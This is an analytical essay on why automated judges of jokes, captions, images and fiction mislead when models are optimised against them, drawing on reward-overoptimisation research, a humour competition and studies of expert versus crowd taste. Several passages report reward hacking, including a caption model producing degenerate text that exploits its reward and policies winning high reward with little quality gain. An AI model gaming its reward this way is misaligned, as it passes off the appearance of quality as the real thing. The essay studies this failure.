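Both methods search for unusually high scores. A joke can get one because it is funny or because the judge greatly overrates it, and a long search finds both kinds. So a judge that ranks existing jokes well can still be a poor guide to making new ones.

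### What fifty attempts are worth

Suppose a joke's quality is how much its intended audience would like it on average. Quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of jokes fall between −1 and 1. The judge's score is the joke's quality plus an error that has the same distribution and is unrelated to quality.

A perfect judge would pick the best of 50 jokes, which would average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean in quality. The imperfect judge's scores are more spread out because quality and error both vary. Their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, so the top score of 50 averages 2.25 × 1.41 = 3.18. Quality and error contribute equally to the scores, so on average half of that 3.18 is error, and the chosen joke is still about 1.6 standard deviations better than average.

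For any judge of this kind, the gain is the perfect judge's gain multiplied by ρ, the correlation between score and quality. Here ρ is 0.71. The share of random pairs that the judge puts in the right order is

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

which comes to 75%. A judge that gets a quarter of pairs wrong therefore still delivers 71% of the possible gain, and adding candidates always helps.

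That result depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. Errors have *heavy tails* if very large ones are more common than that. For example, a second judge could be perfect on 99 jokes in every 100 but give the other one a huge bonus unrelated to its quality, perhaps because of an odd phrase. The bonuses vary so much in size that the joke with the biggest one always wins, however bad it is. With 50 candidates, the chance that none of them has a bonus is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, and the judge then picks the best joke. Otherwise, the expected quality of its pick is only average, so its expected gain overall is 0.61 × 2.25, or about 1.4. The table shows the gain in quality for different numbers of candidates.

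| Candidates | Perfect judge | Normal errors | Rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 1.39 | 1.53 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 2.15 | 0.02 |

The judge with rare huge errors puts 99% of random pairs in the right order, so it would look far better than the other judge in an ordinary prediction experiment. But it is the worse choice for picking from 50 jokes, and with 500, over-optimisation (the fall in the last column) leaves it about as good as picking at random.

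Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved something similar for reinforcement learning in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If the reward model's errors have heavy tails, the trained model can still get an enormous reward with only a small penalty and almost no gain in quality. The reward models examined in the paper seemed to have light-tailed errors, so this may not be how most failures happen.

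### The curve for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in language models. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers that the large model had labelled, then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell.

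For best-of-n selection, the large model's score followed a simple curve:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. d is the square root of the KL divergence, and it grows slowly, from about 1.7 with 50 candidates to 2.4 with 1,000. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), so if α were 1 and β were 0.2, it would peak at d = 2.5, or roughly 1,400 candidates. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, though its formula includes a logarithm. Larger reward models and more training pairs made the decline after the peak less severe.

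No person judged these answers, so the experiment shows how one model's ratings diverge from another's. Later researchers looked for ways to prevent the decline. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that combining several reward models reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in methods that skip the reward model and train the writer directly on preference pairs.

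### Training a caption writer

Carl Lange (2026) tried the whole procedure on *New Yorker* captions in his master's thesis, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*. He first trained a judge on preference pairs from the magazine's caption contest, and it chose the more popular caption in about 65% of test pairs. He then fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on the funniest tenth of the captions for the training cartoons, nearly 70,000 in all, and used reinforcement learning to raise the judge's scores for the model's captions. Some versions also received a reward for captions that were surprising but still related to the cartoon.

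Reinforcement learning had almost no effect. The judge gave the fine-tuned model's captions an average score of 0.847 before it and 0.847 or 0.848 after it, and different versions of the model wrote the same captions about 70% of the time. Other settings did change the writing, but the model then produced degenerate text that exploited the reward.

Lange also asked 46 people to rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons. One caption came from the fine-tuned model, one from a model also trained with reinforcement learning, and one from the top tenth of human entries. In these 920 rankings, people strongly preferred the human captions and didn't rate the captions from reinforcement learning above those from fine-tuning alone.

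The judge, by contrast, preferred the machine captions to human ones about 60% of the time. The two results may be compatible, because the judge compared the machine captions with a sample of all the human test captions, while the people saw only very popular human ones. A model trained on the best entries might beat a typical entry but lose to a good one.

The judge's individual mistakes are better evidence against it. For a cartoon of hunters camped on a mammoth's back, voters preferred "Pachydermatologists" to "I prefer it to the spray", but the judge scored the second caption higher. It penalised typos, dialect and unusual lengths, even when they were part of the joke. It also penalised the @ sign, which appeared in some entries where people had added their names. Removing the sign and everything after it raised a caption's score by about 0.7 standard deviations on average.

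These habits may explain why 65% accuracy was no use for training. A judge can get many pairs of human captions right by rejecting the badly written ones. A fine-tuned model rarely writes captions with typos or somebody's name at the end, so the judge's main skill, spotting bad writing, no longer helps it choose.

*HumorGen* (2026) also found no benefit from further training. Its 7-billion-parameter model won 64% of its comparisons with other models after fine-tuning on selected jokes, 64% after additional training on preference pairs and 58% after reinforcement learning. An automated judge decided these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence of what people find funny than Lange's rankings.

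### The first contest for joke-writing systems

A competition called MWAHAHA, short for Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate, had human voters judge jokes from many more systems. According to SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), each joke had to either respond to a news headline or contain two words that rarely appear together, which made it hard to copy an old joke from the web. The competition held separate contests in English, Spanish and Chinese, and others for captions to short animated images. The organisers supplied no examples of jokes that voters had liked.

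In MWAHAHA, members of the public and paid annotators chose the funnier of two jokes written for the same prompt. The organisers turned the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. Systems could share a rank when the votes didn't separate them clearly, according to the results page.

The competition attracted 309 registered users, and 37 teams entered the final evaluation. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, report that their own baseline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simple prompt, tied for first place in every contest. Most of the elaborate systems that scored higher did so by margins smaller than the uncertainty in the ratings. In *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking* (2026), Castro tells one team that it shared first place with eight other systems, including the baseline.

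No system had a clear lead over the baseline in the final, although an earlier trial had looked more promising for the elaborate systems. *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025) reports a rating of 1282 for one English entry and 1096 for the baseline, a gap well outside the margin of error. But the organisers counted only each participant's highest-rated submission. Picking the best of several uncertain ratings favours lucky submissions, just as picking the highest-scoring joke favours jokes the judge has overrated.

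Tikhonov and Ivanov entered one of the most thorough generate-and-select systems. They had Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 produce 50 candidates for each prompt, removed near-duplicates, and chose among the rest with their 17-feature model of what people find funny. Their system tied for first in English and Chinese and came second in Spanish. Arora, Arowolo and Hoblitzell (2026), in *BAHAHA at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, generated jokes in the styles of various comedians and rated them with a smaller model they had trained on synthetic ratings instead of people's votes.

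One reason choosing from 50 jokes didn't give a clear win is that the judge had learned from a different audience. Tikhonov and Ivanov had hoped to adjust it using votes from the trial, but the competition didn't allow this, so they relied on votes from their website, Humor Arena. The judge was right about 77% of new pairs from that site. If its errors were normally distributed, that would mean a gain of about 1.7 standard deviations from choosing among 50 candidates. On the two other audiences they tested, it was right 61% of the time, which would reduce the gain to about 0.8.

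Another reason is that voters disagree. In the HaHackathon ratings, agreement about how funny a joke is was only 0.124. If the contest's voters agreed that little, a joke 0.8 standard deviations better than average would win only about 58% of votes against an average joke. On the usual rating scale, that is a lead of about 55 points, roughly the width of the margin of error on Tikhonov and Ivanov's English rating, which ran from 1009 to 1064. These rough calculations suggest that selection could have made the jokes somewhat funnier without producing a clear difference in the contest's ratings.

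The result is still discouraging for anyone building such a system, because generating fifty candidates with three expensive models costs far more than generating one joke with a cheap model, and most voters wouldn't notice the difference. Collecting a few thousand votes from the intended audience would probably help more than adding another stage of generation.

### Judges that reject what the user asked for

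Even image judges that predict average taste accurately can misjudge a picture that the painter meant to be ugly or frightening. In *Position*, a paper on how aligning image generators with general taste narrows artistic expression, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether image judges allow for such intentions.

The researchers took 300 ordinary scene descriptions and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for effects that people usually dislike, such as clashing colours, poor lighting or heavy blur. Image generators made one picture from each version. The judges were given the rewritten request and scored both pictures. The researchers used a large vision-language model to determine which picture actually fitted the request better, and its choices agreed closely with those of human checkers.

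HPSv3, a judge trained on human preferences, picked the better-fitting picture only 38% of the time. Five other preference judges scored between 57% and 85%. BLIP, an older and simpler model that only measures how well a picture matches a text, scored 97%, so the difficulty can't have been understanding the request.

The test makes BLIP look slightly better than it is. Judging from the published figures, the ugly picture was the right answer in nearly every pair, so a judge that always chose the uglier picture would have scored close to 100%. The preference judges' low scores are still hard to excuse, because each wrong answer meant choosing a prettier picture over the one the user had asked for.

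Faces gave similar results. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, while trying to change nothing else. When the request described an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher than the happy one only 19% of the time. The figure rose to 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP's figures for the three emotions were 96%, 79% and 95%.

They also used 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur and film grain. HPSv3 scored each photograph and a clean generated picture of the same subject against a description that mentioned the effect. The clean pictures scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs from about 0 to 15. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, and about 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which is lower than the scores of most modern image generators. The comparison with generators is loose because the paintings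 and the generated pictures had different descriptions.

Guo and colleagues trace some of this to how HPSv3's developers chose their data. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. These filters produce clean data about shared taste but remove most of the evidence of private taste, so the judge doesn't learn that some people prefer the other picture.

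Generators trained to score well with such judges can develop the same tendencies. DanceFlux is a version of the image generator Flux trained partly on the scores of HPSv2.1, an earlier judge in the same series. When asked for unpleasant effects, it produced a picture that fitted the request no better than its ordinary picture in about 64% of cases. It made happy faces on request but mostly failed with angry, fearful and sad ones.

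Some models don't fit this pattern. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on another judge, PickScore, produced the requested effects about as often as the original model. Flux Krea, which the start-up Krea trained on its own team's preferences instead of general taste, followed these requests better than any other Flux model. But Krea started from a less heavily trained version of Flux, so we can't tell how much the team's preferences contributed to this result.

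A default that pleases most people is reasonable when the user hasn't said what she wants. Guo and colleagues accept this, but they object to a judge that overrules her stated wishes.

### Why the results look alike

Optimising for a judge can also make works more alike. In 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked an early version of ChatGPT for jokes 1,008 times, and over 90% of its answers were the same 25 jokes, according to Tikhonov and Ivanov.

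Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for such repetition in more than 70 language models. They collected about 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer. On a set of 100 requests, they had models answer each one 50 times and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver.

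Some similarity is inevitable, since every answer to that request is about time. But a user who switches to another company's model for fresh ideas will often get the same ones. Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each item, and found that reward models and automated judges matched human judgements less well on items where people disagreed with each other. They released the requests and judgements so that developers can test models for sameness as well as quality.

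They didn't establish what causes it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of it to the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to take in. The researchers tested whether this affects ratings on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, meaning the one to which a language model assigned a higher probability.

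Training magnifies even a small preference of this kind. Suppose raters' scores are the true quality plus α times the logarithm of the text's original probability. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model then raises each original probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the power is 6. If the model originally told two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time, it would tell them 92% and 8% of the time after training.

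Their remedy needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes with the probability of each, instead of a single joke, and this prompts the model to describe a range of answers. In creative writing, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking directly. Tikhonov and Ivanov used a similar method to find less likely jokes for the competition. Prompting this way changes what the user gets, but leaves the raters' preference for typical text in the training data.

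Best-of-n selection also works less well when the candidates are similar. In the example with normal errors, halving the spread in the candidates' quality while keeping the judge's errors the same cuts the gain from 50 candidates from 1.59 to 0.50. The candidates differ less, and the judge's errors hide more of the difference. If 50 jokes are all variations on the same idea, even an excellent judge can't find a very good one.

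### Showy prose

People who read a lot of fiction by language models complain about its style as well as its repetition. In a post called *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that stories by DeepSeek's R1 rely on the "eyeball kick", a term he takes from Allen Ginsberg for a flashy phrase that impresses at first glance. In one story, a jar of laughter shatters and the laughter pools on the floor like amber. In another, a woman's shadow uncoils from her feet like a snake made of smoke. Another critic, Coagulopath, lists recurring habits, such as attaching abstract things to physical ones and reusing the same few dozen images of echoes, whispers and rivers.

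Scott Alexander suggests that these habits come from training on the choices of inexperienced raters. A striking image is easy to produce, and it wins over a reader deciding quickly between two stories. He thinks bad taste in general consists of easy tricks that please newcomers and annoy anyone who has seen them too often.

This evidence is criticism rather than measurement. The critics chose their examples because they were bad, and nobody counted how often such phrases appear before and after training on preferences. Alexander's account of how the models were trained is a guess. His claim that R1 was small even for early 2025 is doubtful, because the model has 671 billion parameters, though it uses only a fraction of them at a time.

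Still, the criticism is about repetition across stories, which preference pairs can't record. A reader who compares two stories may prefer the one with the jar of laughter, and may go on preferring such stories in every pair she sees. But it bothers her to find the same device in the twentieth story, and no single comparison measures that. A reward model could therefore predict each of her choices correctly, and a model trained with it could still produce work she can't stand.

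### Companies that train for taste

Several companies now say they can teach models better taste by using better judges. In Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* (2026), the data company Surge says it has poets and other published writers compare pairs of AI-generated works. Taste Labs has raised $18.5 million to collect experts' judgements, beginning with design. Contra Labs offers developers feedback from a network of 1.7 million creative workers, and says the leading workers can earn about $50 to $250 an hour. Figma's designers pick out "great" and "good" examples for training its models, and Krea gets feedback from the architecture firm Henning Larsen.

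Using experts might help with the problem Alexander describes, because experienced readers tire of gimmicks sooner. But someone still has to decide whose taste to use. Surge's Nick Heiner says the result depends on the experts, how the company writes their instructions and weights their choices, and the taste of the people running the project.

The companies disagree about how far this can go. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, says models with taste are inevitable and expects them very soon. Ben Huffman of Contra thinks models can improve from experts' preferences but will never make anything truly tasteful. Both sell human feedback, and neither offers a measurement to support his prediction. Ben Blumenrose, an investor in design companies, says AI-generated websites are five times better than a year ago. That is a professional's impression, and even if he is right, the improvement could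 come from more capable models rather than from training for taste.

Spangher and colleagues, who work outside Meta, tried part of its method, the self-revising rubrics, and found that the revisions didn't help with new jokes. A company could test its own training by asking people who supplied none of the data to compare the model's work from before and after training, without telling them which is which. Each person would need to read dozens of pieces by the same model, because a reader who sees only one image like "a jar of shattered laughter" may well be charmed by it.

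## Comparisons of what audiences like with what experts value

A data company that pays poets to compare stories assumes that poets can tell good writing from writing that people merely like. If they can, a model trained on ordinary readers' choices could learn exactly what those readers like and still not learn what makes a story good.

Agreement among experts is one possible sign of a work's worth. Other possible signs are that its audience still likes it after seeing it dozens of times, that it keeps its admirers long after its style has gone out of fashion, and that people stand by their enjoyment when they think it over, which few do after three hours of scrolling through videos. All of these signs can mislead. Experts may agree because they had the same teachers, and an old novel may survive because schools assign it.

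Signs of a work's value can also conflict. When the painter Gustave Caillebotte died in 1894, he left France his collection of works by Monet, Renoir, Degas and their friends. The Cornell psychologist Cutting (2003) reports that the influential salon painter Jean-Léon Gérôme called such pictures "filth", and that the state eventually took only about half of the collection. These artists' works now form the core of the Impressionist canon.

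### Caption experts and the caption crowd

*The New Yorker*'s caption contest lets researchers compare expert and popular taste directly. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, one professional with long experience in the contest took the same kinds of test as the models. The expert made no mistakes on two tests built from finalists' captions, but agreed with the crowd only 60% of the time on pairs of captions that the crowd had ranked far apart, and 40% on pairs ranked close together. Vural and colleagues suggest that experts look for originality and craft, while crowds prefer jokes that more people can follow.

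The paper is unclear about how many pairs the expert judged. If the expert judged fifteen of each kind, as the non-experts did, the two scores are nine right answers (60%) and six (40%). Random guessing would give nine or more about 30% of the time, and six or fewer just as often. If the expert judged all 350 pairs of each kind that the models did, 40% is far too low to be chance, and this expert tended to prefer the less popular caption.

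The perfect scores may not be evidence of taste either, because the magazine prints its finalists and a professional who has followed the contest for years could remember many of them.

The five experts whom Zhou and colleagues tested in 2025 agreed with the crowd more often, on 78% of wide pairs. If each expert had a 78% chance of agreeing with the crowd on every pair, independently of the others, their majority vote would have matched the crowd's choice about 93% of the time. It matched only 84% of the time, so the experts tended to disagree with the crowd on the same captions, as they would if they shared a standard that the crowd lacked.

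They would also do so if some pairs were harder than others, or if the crowd's ranking was unreliable for certain captions. Fifty pairs are too few to tell which explanation is correct. Researchers could take the pairs on which most experts disagreed with the crowd and show them to new experts and new voters. If the two groups split the same way again, the experts would have a standard of their own, though not necessarily the right one.

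### Does liking survive repetition?

People tend to like things more after seeing or hearing them repeatedly, even if they don't remember the earlier times. Psychologists call this the *mere exposure effect*, and it is a problem for anyone who treats lasting popularity as a sign of worth. Museums and publishers keep reproducing famous pictures, so people might like those pictures because they are famous.

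Cutting tested this idea with 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures. Each pair matched a picture from Caillebotte's collection with another by the same artist that was similar in style and subject. Cutting and an assistant searched Cornell's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of these pictures in 980 books. In his studies of adults, people chose the more often reproduced picture about 57% of the time, although in the first study they recognised fewer than 3% of the images. They had no preference for the pictures Caillebotte had owned.

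Children didn't tend to prefer the paintings that had been reproduced more often. This fits Cutting's theory, since children have had less time to absorb the images that are popular in their culture. But they have also had less practice looking at paintings, and Hume thought a good judge needed such practice.

Viewers might prefer the more published pictures because they are better, and publishers might reproduce them more often for the same reason. Cutting tested this by changing how often students saw each picture. At the start of 21 lectures in a perception course, he showed students about a dozen pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, the less published picture in each of 51 pairs appeared four times and the more published one appeared once. When 116 students then chose between the pictures in each pair, they picked the more published one 48% of the time,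 compared with 57% for an earlier class that hadn't seen the slides.

Cutting argues that people who judged quality alone wouldn't have changed their choices because of a few slides. That is hard to dispute, although he compared classes two years apart instead of assigning students to groups at random. But the result doesn't rule out an influence of quality. After four times as much exposure to the less famous pictures, the students were almost evenly split and hadn't turned against the famous ones. Quality also had little chance to affect their choices, because Cutting had matched each picture with another by the same accomplished painter.

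In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) repeatedly showed people paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". People liked Kinkade's paintings less after repeated viewing, which is evidence that exposure does not always increase liking.

Accounts of the other half of the experiment differ. In the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, co-author Matthew Kieran says that people came to like Millais more. The team's own summary, *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013), says only that liking for Millais didn't fall as it did for Kinkade. The drop for Kinkade is therefore better supported than the idea that good paintings grow on people.

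Based on this result, Meskin and colleagues propose a rough test of badness, which is that a work is probably bad if people like it less the more they see it. They considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another example of bad art in their online follow-up experiments, but dropped him after they started to like his pictures. Researchers who exclude every bad painter whose work improves with exposure will always find that people like bad art less the more they see it. To test the theory, the team would have had to keep Eloyan and see whether other viewers also changed their minds.

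Boredom could also explain the result. With music, liking can rise over the first few hearings and fall after many more. Liking for a pretty, simple picture might peak sooner than liking for a complicated one. People also tire of great songs when they hear them too often. Kinkade and Millais also differ in many ways besides quality. A better experiment would use dozens of painters on each side, with critics choosing them in advance.

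Even if the test doesn't measure worth, the experiment matters for models trained to predict people's preferences, because most preference pairs record first impressions. Suppose two pictures win equally often at first sight, but people tire of one within a week and keep the other on the wall for years. A model trained on first impressions would score them equally. To learn the difference, it would need ratings made after many viewings, which hardly anyone collects.

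### Who prefers AI writing?

Researchers have given ordinary readers and experts the same blind comparisons of human and AI writing. Porter and Machery's 2024 study, an early one that attracted a lot of attention, used GPT-3.5, an old model even then, to imitate ten well-known poets. The readers, most of whom weren't experts, did slightly worse than chance at telling the imitations from the real poems, and rated the imitations higher. Porter and Machery suggested that this was because the AI poems were easier to understand. Someone who reads poetry every day might consider that ease a flaw.

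*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) included both expert readers, who were 28 writers from leading American postgraduate creative writing (MFA) programmes, and 516 college-educated general readers. The MFA writers and three AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and models received the same instructions, which included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen.

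Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI one, without knowing which was which. In some comparisons they chose the better-written excerpt, and in others the one closer to the author's style. The MFA writers were also the expert readers, though none judged their own work.

In the second part of the study, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut each book into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to write the original passage from the description. They left the passages that the human writers had to emulate out of the training data. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt.

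| Question and AI version | MFA readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted AI | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted AI | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report most of these results as odds ratios, which make the preferences sound stronger. After fine-tuning, experts preferred the AI excerpt for style 74% of the time, or by about 2.9 to one. The reported odds ratio is 8.16 because it divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt (0.74/0.26) by the odds of choosing the human one (0.26/0.74), which squares the ordinary odds. It could be misread as a preference of eight to one, or 89%. The percentages for prompted AI in the table come from reversing the same calculation.

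With prompted AI, the experts and the general readers gave opposite answers, on average, about which excerpts were better written. Both groups were asked the same question about quality, and nobody had to say which excerpt they enjoyed, so this wasn't simply a disagreement between worth and liking. A model trained on the general readers' answers would have learned to prefer the text that experts rejected, even though its developers had asked about quality.

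The experts also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. The study's agreement statistics imply that two experts picked the same excerpt as better written in about 77% of the comparisons with prompted AI, compared with about 55% for two general readers. With fine-tuned AI, the figures were about 84% and 63%. The experts mostly agreed about which fine-tuned excerpts were better than the human writing, so those excerpts didn't confuse them.

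Such strong agreement suggests that the experts applied a common standard, but they may have learned it in similar classrooms. They may also have recognised a chatbot's style. If so, the comparison wasn't fully blind, even with names hidden. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like Pangram rated a prompted excerpt, the less often experts chose it. The number of clichés accounted for only about 16% of this link. The rest could reflect other weaknesses in the prose, or a dislike of anything that sounded like ChatGPT.

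The fine-tuned models learned from the authors' books rather than from preference pairs. Their training still reflected expert taste, because most of the chosen authors had won prizes. Developers who want to please expert readers may therefore do better to start by training a model to imitate admired works than by rewarding it for winning a crowd's votes. However, the study didn't compare those two methods, and a model that writes well in Rushdie's style may not be able to judge a new writer with an original style.

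The experts' preference for the fine-tuned AI's writing quality is also less certain than the general readers'. The margin of error runs from about 52% to 63%, and the comparison used only 30 AI excerpts, one for each author. The human writers had seen 20 samples of an author's prose, while the model had trained on nearly everything the author had published. The writers were also imitating someone else, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the AI to these writers' own best work. The prompted models date from 2024, and current ones might do better with experts without fine-tuning.

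### When people know that a machine made it

Porter and Machery also tested how readers' beliefs about who wrote a poem affect their ratings of it. They randomly assigned readers to three groups, telling one that the poems were by people, another that they were by AI, and the third nothing about who wrote them. Some of these labels were false. Readers who believed that AI had written the poems gave them lower ratings.

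*Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* (2024) found a similar conflict with pictures. Participants couldn't reliably tell AI images from human ones, and they liked the AI images more than the human works the researchers had selected. Yet they gave lower ratings to images they believed were AI-made. This could be because people assume that pictures they already dislike were made by AI. Porter and Machery's study rules out this explanation for the poems, because they assigned the labels at random, regardless of whether readers liked the poems.

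Whether the effect is a bias depends on what the reader is judging. If she thinks a line's rhythm is worse after learning that a machine wrote it, she is mistaken, because the line sounds the same. But a poem about a brother's death may move her partly because she believes that someone lost a brother. Readers feel cheated when a memoir turns out to be invented, even though its text is the same, and few people would call them prejudiced. Walton's argument that a work's origin helps determine how we should see it also supports treating authorship as relevant.

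Researchers could distinguish prejudice from a reasonable response to new information by asking about rhythm, imagery and sincerity separately. If the label lowered only the sincerity ratings, the response would look reasonable, but if it lowered the rhythm ratings just as much, the response would look like prejudice.

The label matters for predicting what readers will like, whether or not they are being fair. A model trained on blind ratings will overestimate how much people enjoy AI stories if the publisher has to disclose that AI wrote them. Chakrabarty and colleagues say they don't know whether their readers' preferences would stay the same if AI use were disclosed. They add that people might buy the AI version anyway if it were much cheaper.

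### What people choose and what they stand by

Experts may find fault with what a person likes, and so may the person. A man may watch a reality show every night and say he wishes he didn't. His viewing record and his considered opinion are both evidence about his preferences, but a recommendation system that uses only the record will keep offering him the show.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a 2023 study by Milli, Carroll and colleagues of about 800 Twitter users. They showed users posts from their personalised feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement such as likes and replies, and posts from a chronological feed. On average, users said they slightly preferred the posts in the personalised feed. They did not prefer its political posts, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side than those in the chronological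 feed.

So engagement was generally a reasonable guide to what people wanted, except in politics, where it was poor because people often react to things they would rather not have seen. The same may be true of shocking jokes and stories that end on contrived cliffhangers, in which case clicks would overstate how glad readers were to have read them.

What people say they want isn't always a better guide. Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by users' stated preferences would reduce the anger, but might also show people fewer posts from those they disagree with. Someone may claim to want documentaries because it sounds respectable. The students who explained their taste in posters were less satisfied with the ones they took home. Asking people later whether they are glad they read a story avoids some of these problems, since they don't have to give reasons or predict their own behaviour.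 But this still measures liking, and a reader can be glad she read a thriller she knows is badly written.

### Is expert taste only a mark of class?

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that people can learn to look down on their own pleasures. In *Distinction* (1979), he used surveys of more than 1,200 French people to argue that taste follows education and social class. Teachers in higher education were far more likely than manual workers to name Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* as a favourite, while workers were more likely to name *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu argued that people from educated families learn the approved responses early, so their taste looks like a natural gift. Their shared taste helps them recognise one another and justifies their social position. On this view, a work's worth is whatever a dominant group likes, and expert agreement shows only that the experts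 belong to the same group.

Some experts have partly admitted this. Cutting quotes the art historian Kenneth Clark, who began sorting pictures into good and bad at the age of nine or ten and later called his career "a long, harmless confidence trick". The experts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study also fit Bourdieu's account. They had all trained in selective programmes that teach what serious prose sounds like, so a sociologist would expect them to agree.

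But a link between taste and class doesn't show that educated people notice nothing real in art. Class also affects who learns to read music, yet a conductor who hears a wrong note in the second violins is hearing a real mistake. A sceptic can reply that the conductor can check the note against a score, while a critic has nothing similar to check a judgment against. This reply is the strongest part of the sceptic's case, because Bourdieu's surveys can't settle the matter by themselves. Their results would look much the same if expensive schools taught children to hear something real in Bach.

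Spangher and colleagues found that expert selectors' choices are easier to put into words than crowds' votes. This doesn't settle whether experts have good reasons for their choices, because they may also have learned the accepted phrases along with the accepted opinions.

Evidence from people outside the experts' circle would be more useful. If critics notice something real, people who spend time with the works should move towards the critics' opinions even when they aren't told those opinions and gain no status by agreeing. Viewers in Meskin and colleagues' experiment moved towards the critics' low opinion of Kinkade just by looking at his paintings, but some may already have known his reputation. Researchers could repeat the experiment in several countries and social classes, with painters the viewers have never heard of.

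If people from all these backgrounds came to agree with the critics, Bourdieu's theory couldn't easily explain why. A sceptic could still say that the experiment had shown only what people like after enough practice. Hume would have accepted that description, since he based the standard of taste on the responses of practised judges. If each group instead moved towards the taste of its own class, a model trained on critics would be learning the preferences of just another audience.

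## What these judgements show about specifying human values

A model that learns the wrong audience's taste will recommend the wrong jokes, which does little harm. The same mistake is more serious in a system that acts on people's behalf, because the system could do a great deal that nobody wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in the 2000s that human values have so many parts that any short statement of them is dangerous to act on.

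### Why a short wish goes wrong

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. You are in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and your elderly mother is inside. The device doesn't understand English, so you show it her photograph and ask for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

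The request sounded safe because people don't consider plans they would hate, so they don't think to forbid them. Adding more exceptions wouldn't solve the problem. You want your mother alive, but also unburned and not terrified, and you would accept the death of the family dog if there were no other way to save her. Yudkowsky asks whether you would save her at the cost of every copy and every memory of Bach's Little Fugue in G Minor. He concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality.

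Art makes a good example because hardly anyone would think to mention Bach during a fire. Humour may be an even better one. Yudkowsky guessed that intelligent aliens would probably feel something like pleasure and pain but would probably have no sense of humour. If he is right, a machine won't come to share our sense of humour just by becoming intelligent, and would have to get it from us.

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) makes the stronger claim that leaving out a single value can ruin nearly everything. His main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might seek the feeling of making a discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

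A single omission from a description of human values can do a lot of damage. Suppose a program has to fill 100 slots at a comedy night with jokes. The best joke is worth 10 points to the audience, and the best hundred different jokes are worth an average of 6 points each. If its instructions omit the audience's dislike of repetition, the program will schedule the best joke 100 times and predict a total of 1,000 points instead of 600. If the audience enjoys each repeat half as much as the one before, the actual total will be just under 20.

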